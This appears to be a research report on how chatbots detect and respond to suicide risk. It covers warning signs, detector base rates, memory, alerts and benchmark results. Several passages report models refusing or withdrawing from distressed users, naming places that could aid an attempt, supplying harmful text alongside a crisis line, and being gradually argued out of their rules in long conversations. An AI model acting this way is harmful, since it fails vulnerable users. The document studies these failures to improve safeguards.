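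Researchers can measure these changes by sending people short questions on their phones several times a day. *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation* describes a study of 54 people with a recent suicide attempt who answered four times a day for 28 days. About a third of their ratings of suicidal ideation differed from the previous one by at least one standard deviation, a large change over a few hours. *The Use of Mobile Assessments for Monitoring Mental Health in Youth*, an umbrella review, also reports from a wider set of studies that ideation often rises or falls sharply within hours.

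Even these studies may miss the fastest changes. Wichelhaus, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, point out that asking questions several hours apart can obscure what happens in between. Questions that far apart would have missed most of the Austrian patients who went from thought to attempt within minutes.

For a chatbot, this means that a user who says at breakfast that they are safe may not be safe later in the day. A user who was in crisis last night may also be much better this morning, and treating them as though they were still in crisis could be both wrong and tiring for them.

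### Whether asking does harm

The evidence suggests that asking about suicide does not plant the idea, though people often fear it will. In a survey described in *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, 65% of research ethics committee members worried that taking part in suicide research might increase a participant's risk. The review reports that discussing suicide with patients often reduces their distress and suicidal thoughts. In one small study, 17 of 20 patients with bipolar disorder said that talking about suicide did not distress them. Frequent questions also seem safe. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Self-Harm Thoughts and Behaviors* found no strong evidence that repeatedly reporting one's state of mind makes it worse.

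This evidence is limited for chatbots because clinicians and researchers asked the questions and could respond if the answer was yes, and the people answering were mostly patients or volunteers who expected such questions. A question from a chatbot in the middle of a homework session may feel different.

Confiding in someone online may also affect people differently from answering a clinician's question. *The Impact of Suicidality-Related Internet Use*, a Japanese study, followed internet users over time and found that those who had disclosed suicidal thoughts online later had more of them. They may already have been getting worse. But the result is a reason to look closely at the reply to a disclosure, because the question alone can't explain whether someone ends up better or worse.

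*How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* cites earlier work showing that the wording of doctors' questions biases patients' answers. A question phrased to expect a no, such as "You're not thinking of anything like that, are you?", makes it easier to say no. Asking "Are you thinking of suicide?" leaves both answers open.

### The same sign in different lives

Some warning signs contradict each other. *Signs of current suicidality in men*, a systematic review, lists both anger and calmness among the signs before a suicide attempt, and a newly positive mood among those before a death. The usual explanation for the calm is that the person has decided to die and feels relieved. Few studies have tested this, and people recovering from depression usually feel better too, so calm means little unless the clinician knows what came before it.

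Giving things away has the same problem. In Bagge's study, preparing one's affairs had the strongest association with a suicide attempt, with odds about 36 times higher (uncertainty range about 4 to nearly 350). But the study counted a gift, a will or a settled bill only if the person said they had done it to prepare for their own suicide. That reason isn't visible to a neighbour who receives the gift or to a chatbot, so the figure doesn't apply to gifts in general.

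Patients' own lists vary as well. *Suicide warning signs of self-identification in patients with mood disorders* examined the signs Chinese patients wrote in their safety plans. The patients typically named two or three together, such as low mood with insomnia or with a wish to avoid people. If a patient lists headaches, they are a warning sign for that patient but not for most other people.

Two invented cases show how this works in practice.

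Tom, 61, writes that he feels calm for the first time in months. He has given his fishing gear to a neighbour's son and wants help with a letter thanking his brother for everything.

If Tom has been asking all week about shipping furniture to Portugal, his retirement there explains the calm, the gift and the letter, and the chatbot can help him write it. But if he wrote three weeks ago that his wife had died and he saw no reason to go on, the same message follows a recent loss and a sign from the experts' list. A clinician would want to know what had changed, and would ask directly whether he was thinking of suicide before turning to the letter. Tom may only be coming through the worst of his grief, in which case he can say so. If there are no earlier messages, it is natural to ask what has brought the calm.

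Leila, 23, asks a factual question about a medicine just after midnight. She says she has been drinking since her girlfriend left her that afternoon. She has not mentioned suicide.

In Bagge's study, drinking and a break-up were both more common before a suicide attempt, but they were also fairly common the day before, when about one patient in nine had drunk alcohol and one in seven had had an upsetting event with someone. Leila probably wants to know whether her usual tablet is safe after wine. The chatbot can tell her what the label says about alcohol, and the combination of signs is enough reason to ask whether she is thinking of suicide.

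If she says no, her answer should lower concern without removing it, since about half of those who die by suicide have recently said the same. Asking repeatedly would suggest that the chatbot doesn't believe her, so it makes more sense to accept the answer, keep to the cautious default on medicines, and notice if her next messages change. If she had mentioned a past attempt or a plan, a no would carry less weight, and it would be sensible to suggest that she ask a friend to keep the medicine overnight, whatever her answer.

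### Searching online before a crisis

It is unclear how soon danger follows a search for information about suicide, though such searches are often treated as a sign of immediate danger. *Internet Search Activity of Young People With Mood Disorders* (Moon, Van Meter and colleagues, 2021) examined the Google histories of 43 people aged 15 to 30 who had been hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. In the three months before admission, 27 of the 43 had made searches related to suicide.

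| When they made these searches | People |
|---|---|
| Only in the last week before admission | 4 |
| Only within the last three weeks | 6 |
| Only four or more weeks before | 14 |

The three remaining searchers fit none of these groups, presumably because their searches were spread over a longer period. More than half of the 27 had stopped at least four weeks before admission, and 16 of the 43 had made no such searches. For many of these young people, searching looked more like a risk factor than a sign of danger within hours. The sample is small, and everyone in it had a mood disorder. The study also had no comparison group of similar people who stayed out of hospital, so it can't show how often people make the same searches without being admitted.

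Thirty-three of them also searched for topics related to getting help, such as clinics, therapists or what happens on a psychiatric ward, but only three looked for a crisis line. Offering only a phone number would not have given most of them what they were looking for.

Clinicians seldom hear about patients' suicide-related internet use. Bojanić, Kenworthy and colleagues (2024), in *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients*, interviewed 12 mental health clinicians in England. None routinely asked patients about such use, partly because neither their training nor the standard risk assessment covered it. Some also feared that asking would give patients ideas. When patients did mention it, they were usually talking about their plans. One psychologist said that patients were quite open about having researched means but less open about whether they intended to act.

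Based on their experience, the clinicians placed this research between suicidal thoughts and intent. They saw it as a chance to step in, because someone who is still looking may not have a plan. They also worried that knowing more could shorten the time from thought to attempt. Both ideas fit Moon's timings, although 12 interviews can't establish either. A chatbot receives the question when the person asks it, which may be weeks before a clinician hears of it, if one ever does.

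### What a conversation in text can show

Most warning signs are things that other people notice, and a chatbot has only what the person types.

| Sign | What text can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Talk of death or suicide | The words, at the time the person writes them | Tone of voice, and what they have told anyone else |
| Despair, feeling trapped or feeling like a burden | Direct statements and many indirect ones | The feelings of someone who writes only about other things |
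| Change of mood, including sudden calm | A difference from earlier messages | How the person usually is, if there are no earlier messages |
| Alcohol or drugs | A mention, or possibly garbled typing | How much they have taken, and whether the typing is only tiredness |
| Withdrawal | A statement that they see nobody | The unanswered calls that a friend would notice |
| Preparing for death | A request for help with a will or a farewell letter | Gifts, settled bills and the reason for them |
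| Disturbed sleep or agitation | Messages at odd hours, which may mean only a night shift | Pacing, restlessness and exhaustion |

People may not mention suicidal thoughts even when they write at length about their mental health. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* used language models to judge from adults' written answers how much support they needed. The models seemed to miss suicidality in particular until the researchers added an explicit question about it. A classifier that reads only what users volunteer would probably miss it too, and a larger model can't recover something the person never wrote.

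Chat logs also have an advantage over the clinical studies, because they record what someone says and when, whereas Bagge's patients had to recall their feelings several days later. But the evidence on warning signs comes from interviews, police files and phone surveys, so a sign may not mean the same thing when someone types it to a chatbot. Silence is even harder to interpret, because a person who stops replying may have gone to bed or called a friend, or may be in serious danger. A clinician can phone them back or send someone to check on them, but a chatbot usually can't.

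## Tracking context through a conversation and beyond it

The right reply to Tom's request for help with a letter depended on what he had written three weeks earlier. A chatbot can take earlier messages into account only if its designers have decided which remarks it keeps, how it weighs them together and when it stops counting them. Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure of this kind, so the one here combines the clinical findings with arithmetic about rare events. The arithmetic comes first because it limits what any procedure can do.

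### What a flag is worth

Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations involve someone at real risk of suicide, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of the people at risk) and a specificity of 99% (it doesn't flag 99% of everyone else). It would flag 10,890 conversations, of which 900 would be true cases. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged conversations that are true cases, would be about 8%.

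Now suppose the chatbot follows every flag with a direct question about suicide, and that 70% of the people at risk say yes, as do 2% of the others.

| Group | At real risk | Not at risk | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Flagged, and say yes | 630 | 200 | 76% |
| Flagged, and say no | 270 | 9,790 | 3% |
| Never flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 0.01% |

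Asking one question raises the share of true cases from 8% to 76%, but the procedure still misses 370 people at risk, 100 whom the detector never flagged and 270 who said no. The assumption that 70% of flagged people at risk say yes may also be too high, since about half of people with suicidal thoughts deny them in interviews. If only half said yes, the procedure would miss 550.

The detector in this example is about as good as a real one. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs four of the paper's six authors. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model used as a detector had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, so its positive predictive value was 55%. With only six cases, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 100%.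 Even with perfect sensitivity, the detector would do much worse on a general-purpose chatbot. If one conversation in 1,000 were a true case, instead of one in 100, only about 11% of its flags would be right.

By these numbers, a reply triggered by every flag reaches 11 people who are not at risk for each one who is, so it should be one that those 11 will hardly mind. Asking a kind question and leaving out details that would help someone act are both suitable at this low threshold. Setting the user's task aside, or urging them to call someone now, should wait until they answer yes or say something equally clear. Telling a third party needs a still higher threshold, because about one in four people who answer yes are not at real risk. Ending the conversation automatically, as Kristie Carrier's lawsuit demands, would cut off 900 people at risk along with 9,990 others if it happened at every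 flag.

If human reviewers spent five minutes on each, they would need about 900 hours to read the 10,890 flags and about 70 hours to read the 830 conversations in which someone said yes.

### Which cues to keep, and how they add up

A record of dated facts is more useful than a running score because old entries can expire and a reader can check what each one refers to. If an entry reads "Said on Tuesday that he sees no reason to live," a reader can check whether the user was talking about himself or a character in his novel. The facts worth recording are mostly the clinical warning signs that text can show: talk of wanting to die, despair, feeling like a burden, a recent loss, drinking, preparing for death, and any request for method information. A past attempt is also worth recording, though it is a risk factor and gives little indication of whether the user is in immediate danger.

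The interviews by Bagge and colleagues suggest roughly how much weight to give each cue. Drinking was 2.1 times as common just before an attempt as a day earlier, and an upsetting event with someone was 2.6 times as common. If the starting risk is 1 in 1,000 and the two cues are independent, together they raise it to about 1 in 180, which justifies asking a question but is far too low to justify an alarm. The ratios come from comparing people with themselves the day before, so they may not hold when comparing different people. Talk of suicide, for instance, is probably a stronger signal among chatbot users in general than the interviews suggest.

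Cues are seldom independent. Someone whose partner has left may drink, sleep badly and write at three in the morning, all because of the breakup. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) found strong clustering in chatbots' replies. Across 705 conversations, when a reply contained one harmful pattern, such as encouraging attachment, another was 3.6 to 15.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the same reply. Users' cues probably cluster as well, and a detector that counts each one as separate evidence will exaggerate the danger.

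A simple safeguard is that everyday cues alone, however many there are, never take a conversation further than a question:

| Level | What puts a conversation there | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Default | No cue, or one everyday cue such as a bad night | The default for that kind of question |
| Ask | Several everyday cues, one serious cue such as seeing no reason to live, or a loss followed by a question that touches on a method | Ask how the person is, and ask directly about suicide if there is any sign of despair or of a method. Hold back details that would help someone act |
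| Disclosed | The user says they are thinking of suicide | Withhold method information whatever reason the user gives. Ask about a plan and what is within reach, and help them involve someone |
| Immediate danger | The user has already acted, or means to soon | Emergency help before anything else |

The default level does not mean "safe". Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, cite a UK inquiry into 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff who had met these people and could see their histories judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. The protections at the default level, such as never comparing methods, matter because many people in danger will stay at that level.

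### How long a cue counts, and what lowers concern

OpenAI asked clinicians how long ChatGPT should take earlier warning signs into account, but it has not published their answer. The periods below are judgements based on the clinical studies, and no one has compared them with alternatives.

| Cue | How long it counts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking, a row, a sleepless night | Until the next day | Suicidal thoughts often rise and fall within hours |
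| Wanting to die, or looking for a method | Several weeks | Most of the young people who searched online before going into hospital had stopped at least four weeks earlier |
| A past attempt | As long as any record lasts | Risk stays far above average for at least a year |
| Saying no to a direct question | That day | The answer describes only how the person feels now |

A sign of suicide risk from weeks ago should affect only what the chatbot withholds. Someone who wrote two weeks ago about wanting to die loses very little if the chatbot still won't discuss overdoses in detail, but they would soon tire of it if it began every conversation by asking whether they were safe.

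As with Leila, an answer of no lowers concern but doesn't remove it. In the worked example, it lowers the chance of real risk from 8% to about 3%, which is still 27 times the average for all conversations. Concern should also fall if a friend is with the person, if someone else has taken the medicines away, or if an ordinary explanation fits earlier messages, such as Tom's move to Portugal. It should not fall because the person changes the subject or claims, just after a refusal, that the question was for a story.

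### A loss, then a neutral question

Indirect requests test whether a chatbot connects two messages, or two parts of one message. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, wrote ten messages, two for each of five psychiatric symptoms. In one, the user mentions losing a job and then asks a factual question about local places, and the answer could help someone plan a suicide attempt. A reply failed if it named the places. The researchers also inserted the messages at various points in real therapy transcripts to test how models responded mid-conversation.

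GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model both named the places. GPT-4o's reply began with sympathy about the job and suggested contacting a professional, so it had detected the distress and answered anyway. The models replied appropriately to the suicide-related messages about 80% of the time. Sixteen human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time across all ten messages. Five commercial therapy bots did so about half the time, and two of them named the places.

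The test used only two messages per symptom, and because the scoring checked only whether the places appeared, a curt refusal would pass as easily as a caring question. GPT-4o and the Llama models also date from 2024 or earlier. Nobody seems to have repeated the exact test on 2026 models, though related work points the same way. Peart and colleagues cite one study in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements of suicidal ideation but only 51.9% of implicit ones. In another, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o but still missed most culturally specific hints, mentioning the risk behind them in 41.7% of replies, compared with 8.3% for GPT-4o.

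The closest follow-up is Peart and colleagues' own experiment, which varied only the timing of the cues. Three community mental health support workers in London helped write nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for everyday help over 21 messages and mentions five signs of distress in passing. The researchers put either all five signs in the last message or one in every fifth message. Two of the support workers decided what reply each scenario called for, from gently suggesting support to pausing the task, and their answers were almost identical for the two timings. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations in June and July 2026.

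| Model | Met the standard, cues together | Met the standard, cues spread out | At least suggested support, cues spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |

The very low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. GPT-5.5 suggested support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but the support workers wanted more than a suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. A strict standard doesn't explain why Grok 4.3 went from ignoring the distress in 1% of replies to ignoring it in 57%. The researchers tested the models without system prompts or the apps' own safeguards. None of the cues mentioned a suicide plan, so the results concern distress in general. The study also included no conversations in which mild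 remarks add up to nothing and a model should not intervene, so it doesn't show whether Claude, which scored high, also intervenes when it shouldn't.

Under the procedure above, when a user mentions a loss and then asks something that touches on a suicide method, the chatbot asks a question before answering. Most people who ask about local places after losing a job are probably planning a cheap day out, and for them this adds one message. If the user says they are, the chatbot can recommend somewhere to go without supplying the particular detail that raised the concern.

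### Fixed rules, classifiers and the model's own judgement

A fixed rule is the easiest design to audit, and it works the same way on the first message and the thousandth. But rules that look for words wrongly flag the bereaved mother and miss people who don't mention death. Most of Bagge's patients didn't mention it in the hours before an attempt. People also invent their own vocabulary. One Ash user made up a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and Ash's classifier did not react when the user later wrote in the code alone.

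A separate classifier is harder to wear down because flattery and argument in the chat don't change how it works. Its designers can also set its threshold and measure its errors. But it may process too little text or underestimate the severity of what it detects. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that some content had got past its blocks, usually because the classifier had underestimated its severity.

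A model relying on its own judgement can draw on the whole conversation, interpret a private code and ask the user a question. The main fault of this approach is inconsistency, as the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 shows. Peart and colleagues suggest that company guidelines may explain some of the difference. OpenAI's *Model Spec* prohibits the assistant from ever overriding what the user has asked for, while Anthropic's guidelines call for Claude to volunteer information the user would want. The researchers say they can't confirm this explanation with their data.

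Layers help because they fail on different conversations. In 20,000 Ash conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed, and the model had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal thoughts. The result is encouraging, but the audit mainly covered conversations that the language-model detector had flagged. The random sample of 600 contained no failures, which rules out only failure rates above 0.5% of all conversations. On a general-purpose chatbot, that would still allow up to 5,000 failures per million conversations, five times the number of people at risk in the worked example.

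A sensible system uses each design for what it does best. The classifier flags possible risk, the model asks the user about it and writes the reply, and a fixed rule acts on what is already in the record. For instance, once a user has disclosed suicidal thoughts, a rule can block method information however persuasive the next message is.

### Long conversations

OpenAI conceded in 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal intent, then give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer, notes that Anthropic has described similar difficulties and that users can gradually argue a model out of its rules.

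Company figures since then are favourable but hard to compare. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it reported that an update improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A score above 95% can't rise by half, so the two figures must come from different tests or measure different things. The later post also gives no starting score. According to Peart and colleagues, Anthropic reported appropriate responses in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm for Claude Opus 4.5, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Both scores are well below the 98.7% it reported for clearly risky requests.

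Independent research suggests that length is only part of the problem. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, inserted 400 statements at different depths in psychotherapy transcripts and synthetic ones, then asked 49 models and eight clinicians to identify which statements expressed suicidal ideation. They scored them by F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of flags that are correct. Every family of models got worse as the conversation before the statement grew longer, while the clinicians scored 0.86 both with no earlier conversation and after 200 turns. Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns.

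The content of the earlier conversation mattered more than its length, and conversations designed to wear safeguards down did the most damage. Repeating the task instructions restored a median of 89% of what the strongest models had lost in therapy transcripts, but only 38% in the adversarial ones. An app can easily supply the safety instructions again with each reply, along with the dated record of cues, so the model doesn't have to find a remark from 300 messages ago. Peart and colleagues propose testing a summary of this kind.

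Apps need to track the chatbot's behaviour as well as the user's. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that, in 810 simulated conversations, concerning replies increased as the conversations went on. Some worsened gradually, others worsened from the first reply, and in one group the chatbot got worse and then recovered. An app that checks only the latest message would treat a conversation that has been deteriorating for an hour the same as one that has just begun.

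### Memory between conversations

On Sunday a person may tell a chatbot that they want to die, and on Wednesday ask it a routine question about a medicine in a new chat. OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" in May 2026 to connect such conversations. A model trained for the purpose writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and separately from the memory that personalises replies. In its internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. Users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the notes.

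In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. Mistakes in a note persist after the conversation ends. If a note records a brother's suicide attempt as the user's own, it will shape later replies to a user who doesn't know the note exists. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify whether users can read, correct or delete these notes. Letting them do so would catch some errors, but a user in danger might delete a note that protects them. One compromise would be to show users the notes and let them dispute the contents, but keep restricting method information until the note expires.

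*AI and Suicide Prevention* warns that ordinary chatbot memory can support delusions across conversations and deepen a user's dependence on the chatbot. A model that remembers each time a user felt hopeless may also steer later conversations back towards hopelessness. These risks are a good reason to keep the safety record short and separate from ordinary memory, and to use it only when a new message makes it relevant.

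### Estimating age

Age matters to context tracking mainly because it determines whom a company can contact. ChatGPT moves users to its teen version if the birth date they give makes them under 18, or if OpenAI's software estimates from their use that they are minors. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that testers at Common Sense Media, a US organisation that rates technology for families, used adult accounts to send about 1,000 messages over a week that hinted the writer was a child. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen version, even when the testers wrote repeatedly that they were 13 and its replies referred to that age.

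Fowler wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until its protections work, or to check ages more strictly. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, that age verification is an ineffective idea copied from social media regulation. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, nobody receives alerts if a parent has not linked their account to the teenager's, although the teenager still gets the teen version.

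A suicide policy can avoid much of this dispute by withholding method information and asking about safety whatever the user's age, so that a wrong age estimate does not change the most important replies. When a user states their age, the model can also act on it immediately, for example by suggesting they talk to a parent, relative or teacher, without waiting for the account system to update.

### Alerting other people

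OpenAI now offers two kinds of alert for people at risk of suicide. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the one for adults. A user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way, with no extracts from the chat. Parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's get a similar notice.

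Nearly half of the patients Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed had gone from first thought to attempt within ten minutes, so an alert that arrives after 50 minutes would have come too late for them. An alert is more likely to help in a crisis that lasts days. The user also has to set it up in advance, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that this may be difficult for someone who is already struggling. The best time to suggest a trusted contact is probably during a calm conversation some days after a disclosure.

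Alerts to parents have been unreliable. In Fowler's tests on newly linked accounts, a tester posing as a 13-year-old disclosed self-harm, and in some sessions a plan to die, for up to an hour without triggering an alert. Four alerts arrived, all on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, which explains some of the failures, but the testers also saw failures well after that. Parents may take the lack of an alert to mean their child is safe, so an app should tell them plainly that it doesn't.

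OpenAI treats self-harm and violence differently when it comes to notifying the police. In 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to them, because ChatGPT conversations are private. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mentions notifying the police only for an imminent and credible risk to others. The base rates support this caution about self-harm cases. Police visits at the flag stage would reach 11 households in error for each one in danger, and even after a yes, about a quarter of the visits would be mistakes.

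The greatest harm of alerts may be that people stop disclosing suicidal thoughts. *AI and Suicide Prevention* describes a conflict between users' expectation of privacy when they write about these thoughts and the frequent need to share information for prevention. People in the most acute condition may stop first, since they wanted escalation least in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues. Suppose that knowing about alerts cut the share of people at risk who answer yes from 70% to 50%. Of the 900 whom the detector flags, 180 more would hide their thoughts. The alerts would be worth having only if their benefit to the 450 who still disclose outweighed the harm of losing those 180 disclosures. No study has measured either number.

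Alerts that users choose should deter fewer people than alerts imposed on them. A teenager may be writing to a chatbot because of problems at home, and parental alerts don't let them choose someone else to be notified. OpenAI has said it is exploring letting teenagers name a trusted contact, with parental oversight. Peart and colleagues go further and suggest an optional mode that tracks signs of distress across conversations once the user knows what it stores. Telling the user before sending any alert gives them the chance to make the call themselves.

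## What to say when information is withheld

When a chatbot withholds information about a suicide method, whatever led the person to ask remains. The defaults for method information determine what the chatbot leaves out, but not what it should say instead. The easiest reply is a refusal and a phone number, but there are good reasons to think this isn't enough.

### How a refusal can do harm

A chatbot can refuse to give information without refusing to talk. Withholding information may protect someone, but refusing to talk takes away a listener, and *AI and Suicide Prevention* suggests that cutting off a conversation in a crisis may itself do harm. Researchers have measured how often models withdraw, but nobody has followed users after a refusal, so that argument rests on clinical practice.

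*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) tested one open model, OLMo-2-32b. The researchers wrote scripts for five fictional clients, with each message introducing one of seven risk factors, such as a past attempt or hopelessness. Forty-three US therapists and trainees put the messages into their own words, sent them to the model and rated 829 replies. The model nearly always expressed empathy and suggested seeking support, but only 14% of its replies invited the person to keep talking. As conversations went on, the model became more likely to name the risk but less likely to invite the person to keep talking. For a message about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% by the seventh message.

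Each new message added a risk factor and also made the conversation longer, and the study had no comparison conversations about harmless subjects. The model may issue fewer invitations as any conversation goes on. Either way, a user who has just disclosed seven painful things receives fewer invitations.

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals separately from faults in the replies. It tested eight models, most of them small, on 3,247 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another model judged whether each reply refused to engage and checked it for 29 possible faults, such as inattention to what the person wrote, wrong information or agreement with a harmful belief. Sometimes a model saw only the post, sometimes it also saw labels describing the signs of risk, and sometimes it had a protocol that clinicians had helped to write. The table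 shows four of the models on the 1,504 posts from a peer-support forum.

| Model | Faulty replies: post only | With labels | With protocol | Refusals: post only | With labels | With protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% | 21.5% | 18.6% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 12.9% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
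| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Only three of the eight models refused often enough to matter much. Faulty replies were common in all eight, and the main fault was inattention. GPT-4o-mini, for example, was inattentive in 37.7% of its replies to the forum posts, and these made up nearly all its faulty replies. Telling a model that a post showed signs of risk made it refuse less but didn't improve its replies, and it made four models' replies worse. Disabling refusal inside two of the models almost eliminated outright refusals, but faulty replies became more common in five of six comparisons.

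The protocol improved both measures. Faults fell clearly in 22 of 24 comparisons, and refusals fell in the models that had refused most. Some of the improvement may be circular, because the protocol tells the model to acknowledge distress and check on safety, and a judge looking for inattention probably rewards those responses. The judge was also a model, and each test was a single post that its writer had addressed to other people. Still, a page of instructions, which any company can write, made far more difference than a warning label.

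The opposite failure is a reply that offers help but also supplies the harmful material. A study covered in Axios' *Study* (2026) found that models increasingly do both, urging someone to seek support while still writing the suicide-related text they asked for. A reviewer who checks only for a crisis line would pass that reply.

### The parts of a good reply

A good reply starts with what the person wrote. A model can easily express empathy, but a generic sentence of sympathy could fit almost any message. If someone has mentioned a divorce and a night shift, the reply should respond to both.

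The next step is a direct question about suicide, which the clinical evidence suggests does not plant the idea. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers and found that chatbots did not assess risk unprompted and did worst when the disclosure was ambiguous or moderate. Newer models may do better when the disclosure is plain. In one large test in September 2026, 72.6% of first replies asked about the user's safety.

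The refusal needs only one sentence. It should be specific ("I won't go into methods") because "I can't help with that" can sound like a rejection of the person. It shouldn't include a warning about the user's conduct or a speech on the value of life. Most models already avoid preaching. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scored 25 models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, and the median model met 98.2% of the criteria for not moralising.

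The chatbot next needs to find out whether the person has already done something to hurt themselves, whether they have a plan for tonight and whether what they would use is close by. If they have already acted, the reply should put emergency help first. Otherwise the aim can be modest. A clinician interviewed by Psychiatric Times (2025) suggests that a chatbot facing an acute crisis should offer to help the person get through the next ten minutes, which fits how briefly many suicidal crises last.

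The next step is to offer a person or a service, and models often do it incompletely. Among conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, Rein and colleagues found that 35.3% still missed at least one step that clinicians had specified for getting help. Most of those conversations still offered some other route to a human being, but in 18% of them the final reply offered none, and in 5.5% no reply did. The median model met 70.3% of the criteria for pointing to practical help, 46.0% for de-escalation (calming the crisis) and 8.3% for giving safety disclaimers. The best models reached 74.6% on de-escalation and 84.6% on disclaimers.

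One or two sources of help that fit the person's country, age and circumstances are more useful than a long list of phone numbers, because the person may be in no state to choose from a list. A friend may be a better first option than a service.

Finally, the chatbot keeps the conversation open. It can say so plainly, and also say that it is a program that cannot visit or phone anyone. Both points matter because a person can mistake a chatbot's availability for a reason not to tell anybody else.

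### An invented exchange

Owen, 41, writes late on a Sunday that his business failed in the spring, that his wife still thinks he goes to work every morning, and that he is finished. Then he asks for information about a suicide method.

"Keeping that up for months must be exhausting," the chatbot replies. "Are you thinking of suicide? I won't go into methods, but we can talk about all the rest of it."

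Owen says he probably is, and that he's too tired for an argument. Without arguing, the chatbot asks whether he has already hurt himself and whether the thing he has thought of using is nearby. He says he hasn't, but that it's in the house. "Could someone else keep it for a while," the chatbot asks, "or could you sleep somewhere else tonight?"

Owen says his brother lives round the corner, but he won't ring a helpline because the last time he did, the police came. The chatbot replies, "I can see why you wouldn't want that again. Would your brother be easier? You could just text him, 'Rough night, can I come over?' and decide later how much to tell him." It also gives him the emergency number, in case he feels he is about to act, and a crisis line that takes texts. It mentions that he can ask the crisis line at the start when they would involve the police. Owen texts his brother. While he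 waits for an answer, the chatbot asks what his brother is like.

The chatbot never names the method or repeats anything about it, and it doesn't press Owen to confess to his wife. If he asks about the method again, the chatbot should give the same short answer, since he may look for a flaw in a longer one. The most useful thing he says is why he won't ring, and he says it because the chatbot has given him room to.

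### Putting distance between a person and the means

In lethal means safety counselling, a clinician or other helper talks with a person at risk, or their family, about putting time and distance between that person and dangerous items. This applies the reasoning behind a bridge barrier to one household, with the household's agreement. Owen's chatbot does a little of this when it asks who could keep a dangerous item for a while.

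The trials show that such conversations change what people do at home, or what they say they would do. *The Impact of Lethal Means Counseling on Openness to Out‐of‐Home Firearm Storage* (Anestis, Paruk and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial with 232 members of the Mississippi National Guard who had firearms at home. Half had a single conversation of about 15 minutes about storage, and the rest talked for the same length of time about matters such as stress and sleep. Those who discussed storage became more open to letting someone they trusted keep their firearms if they were ever highly distressed.

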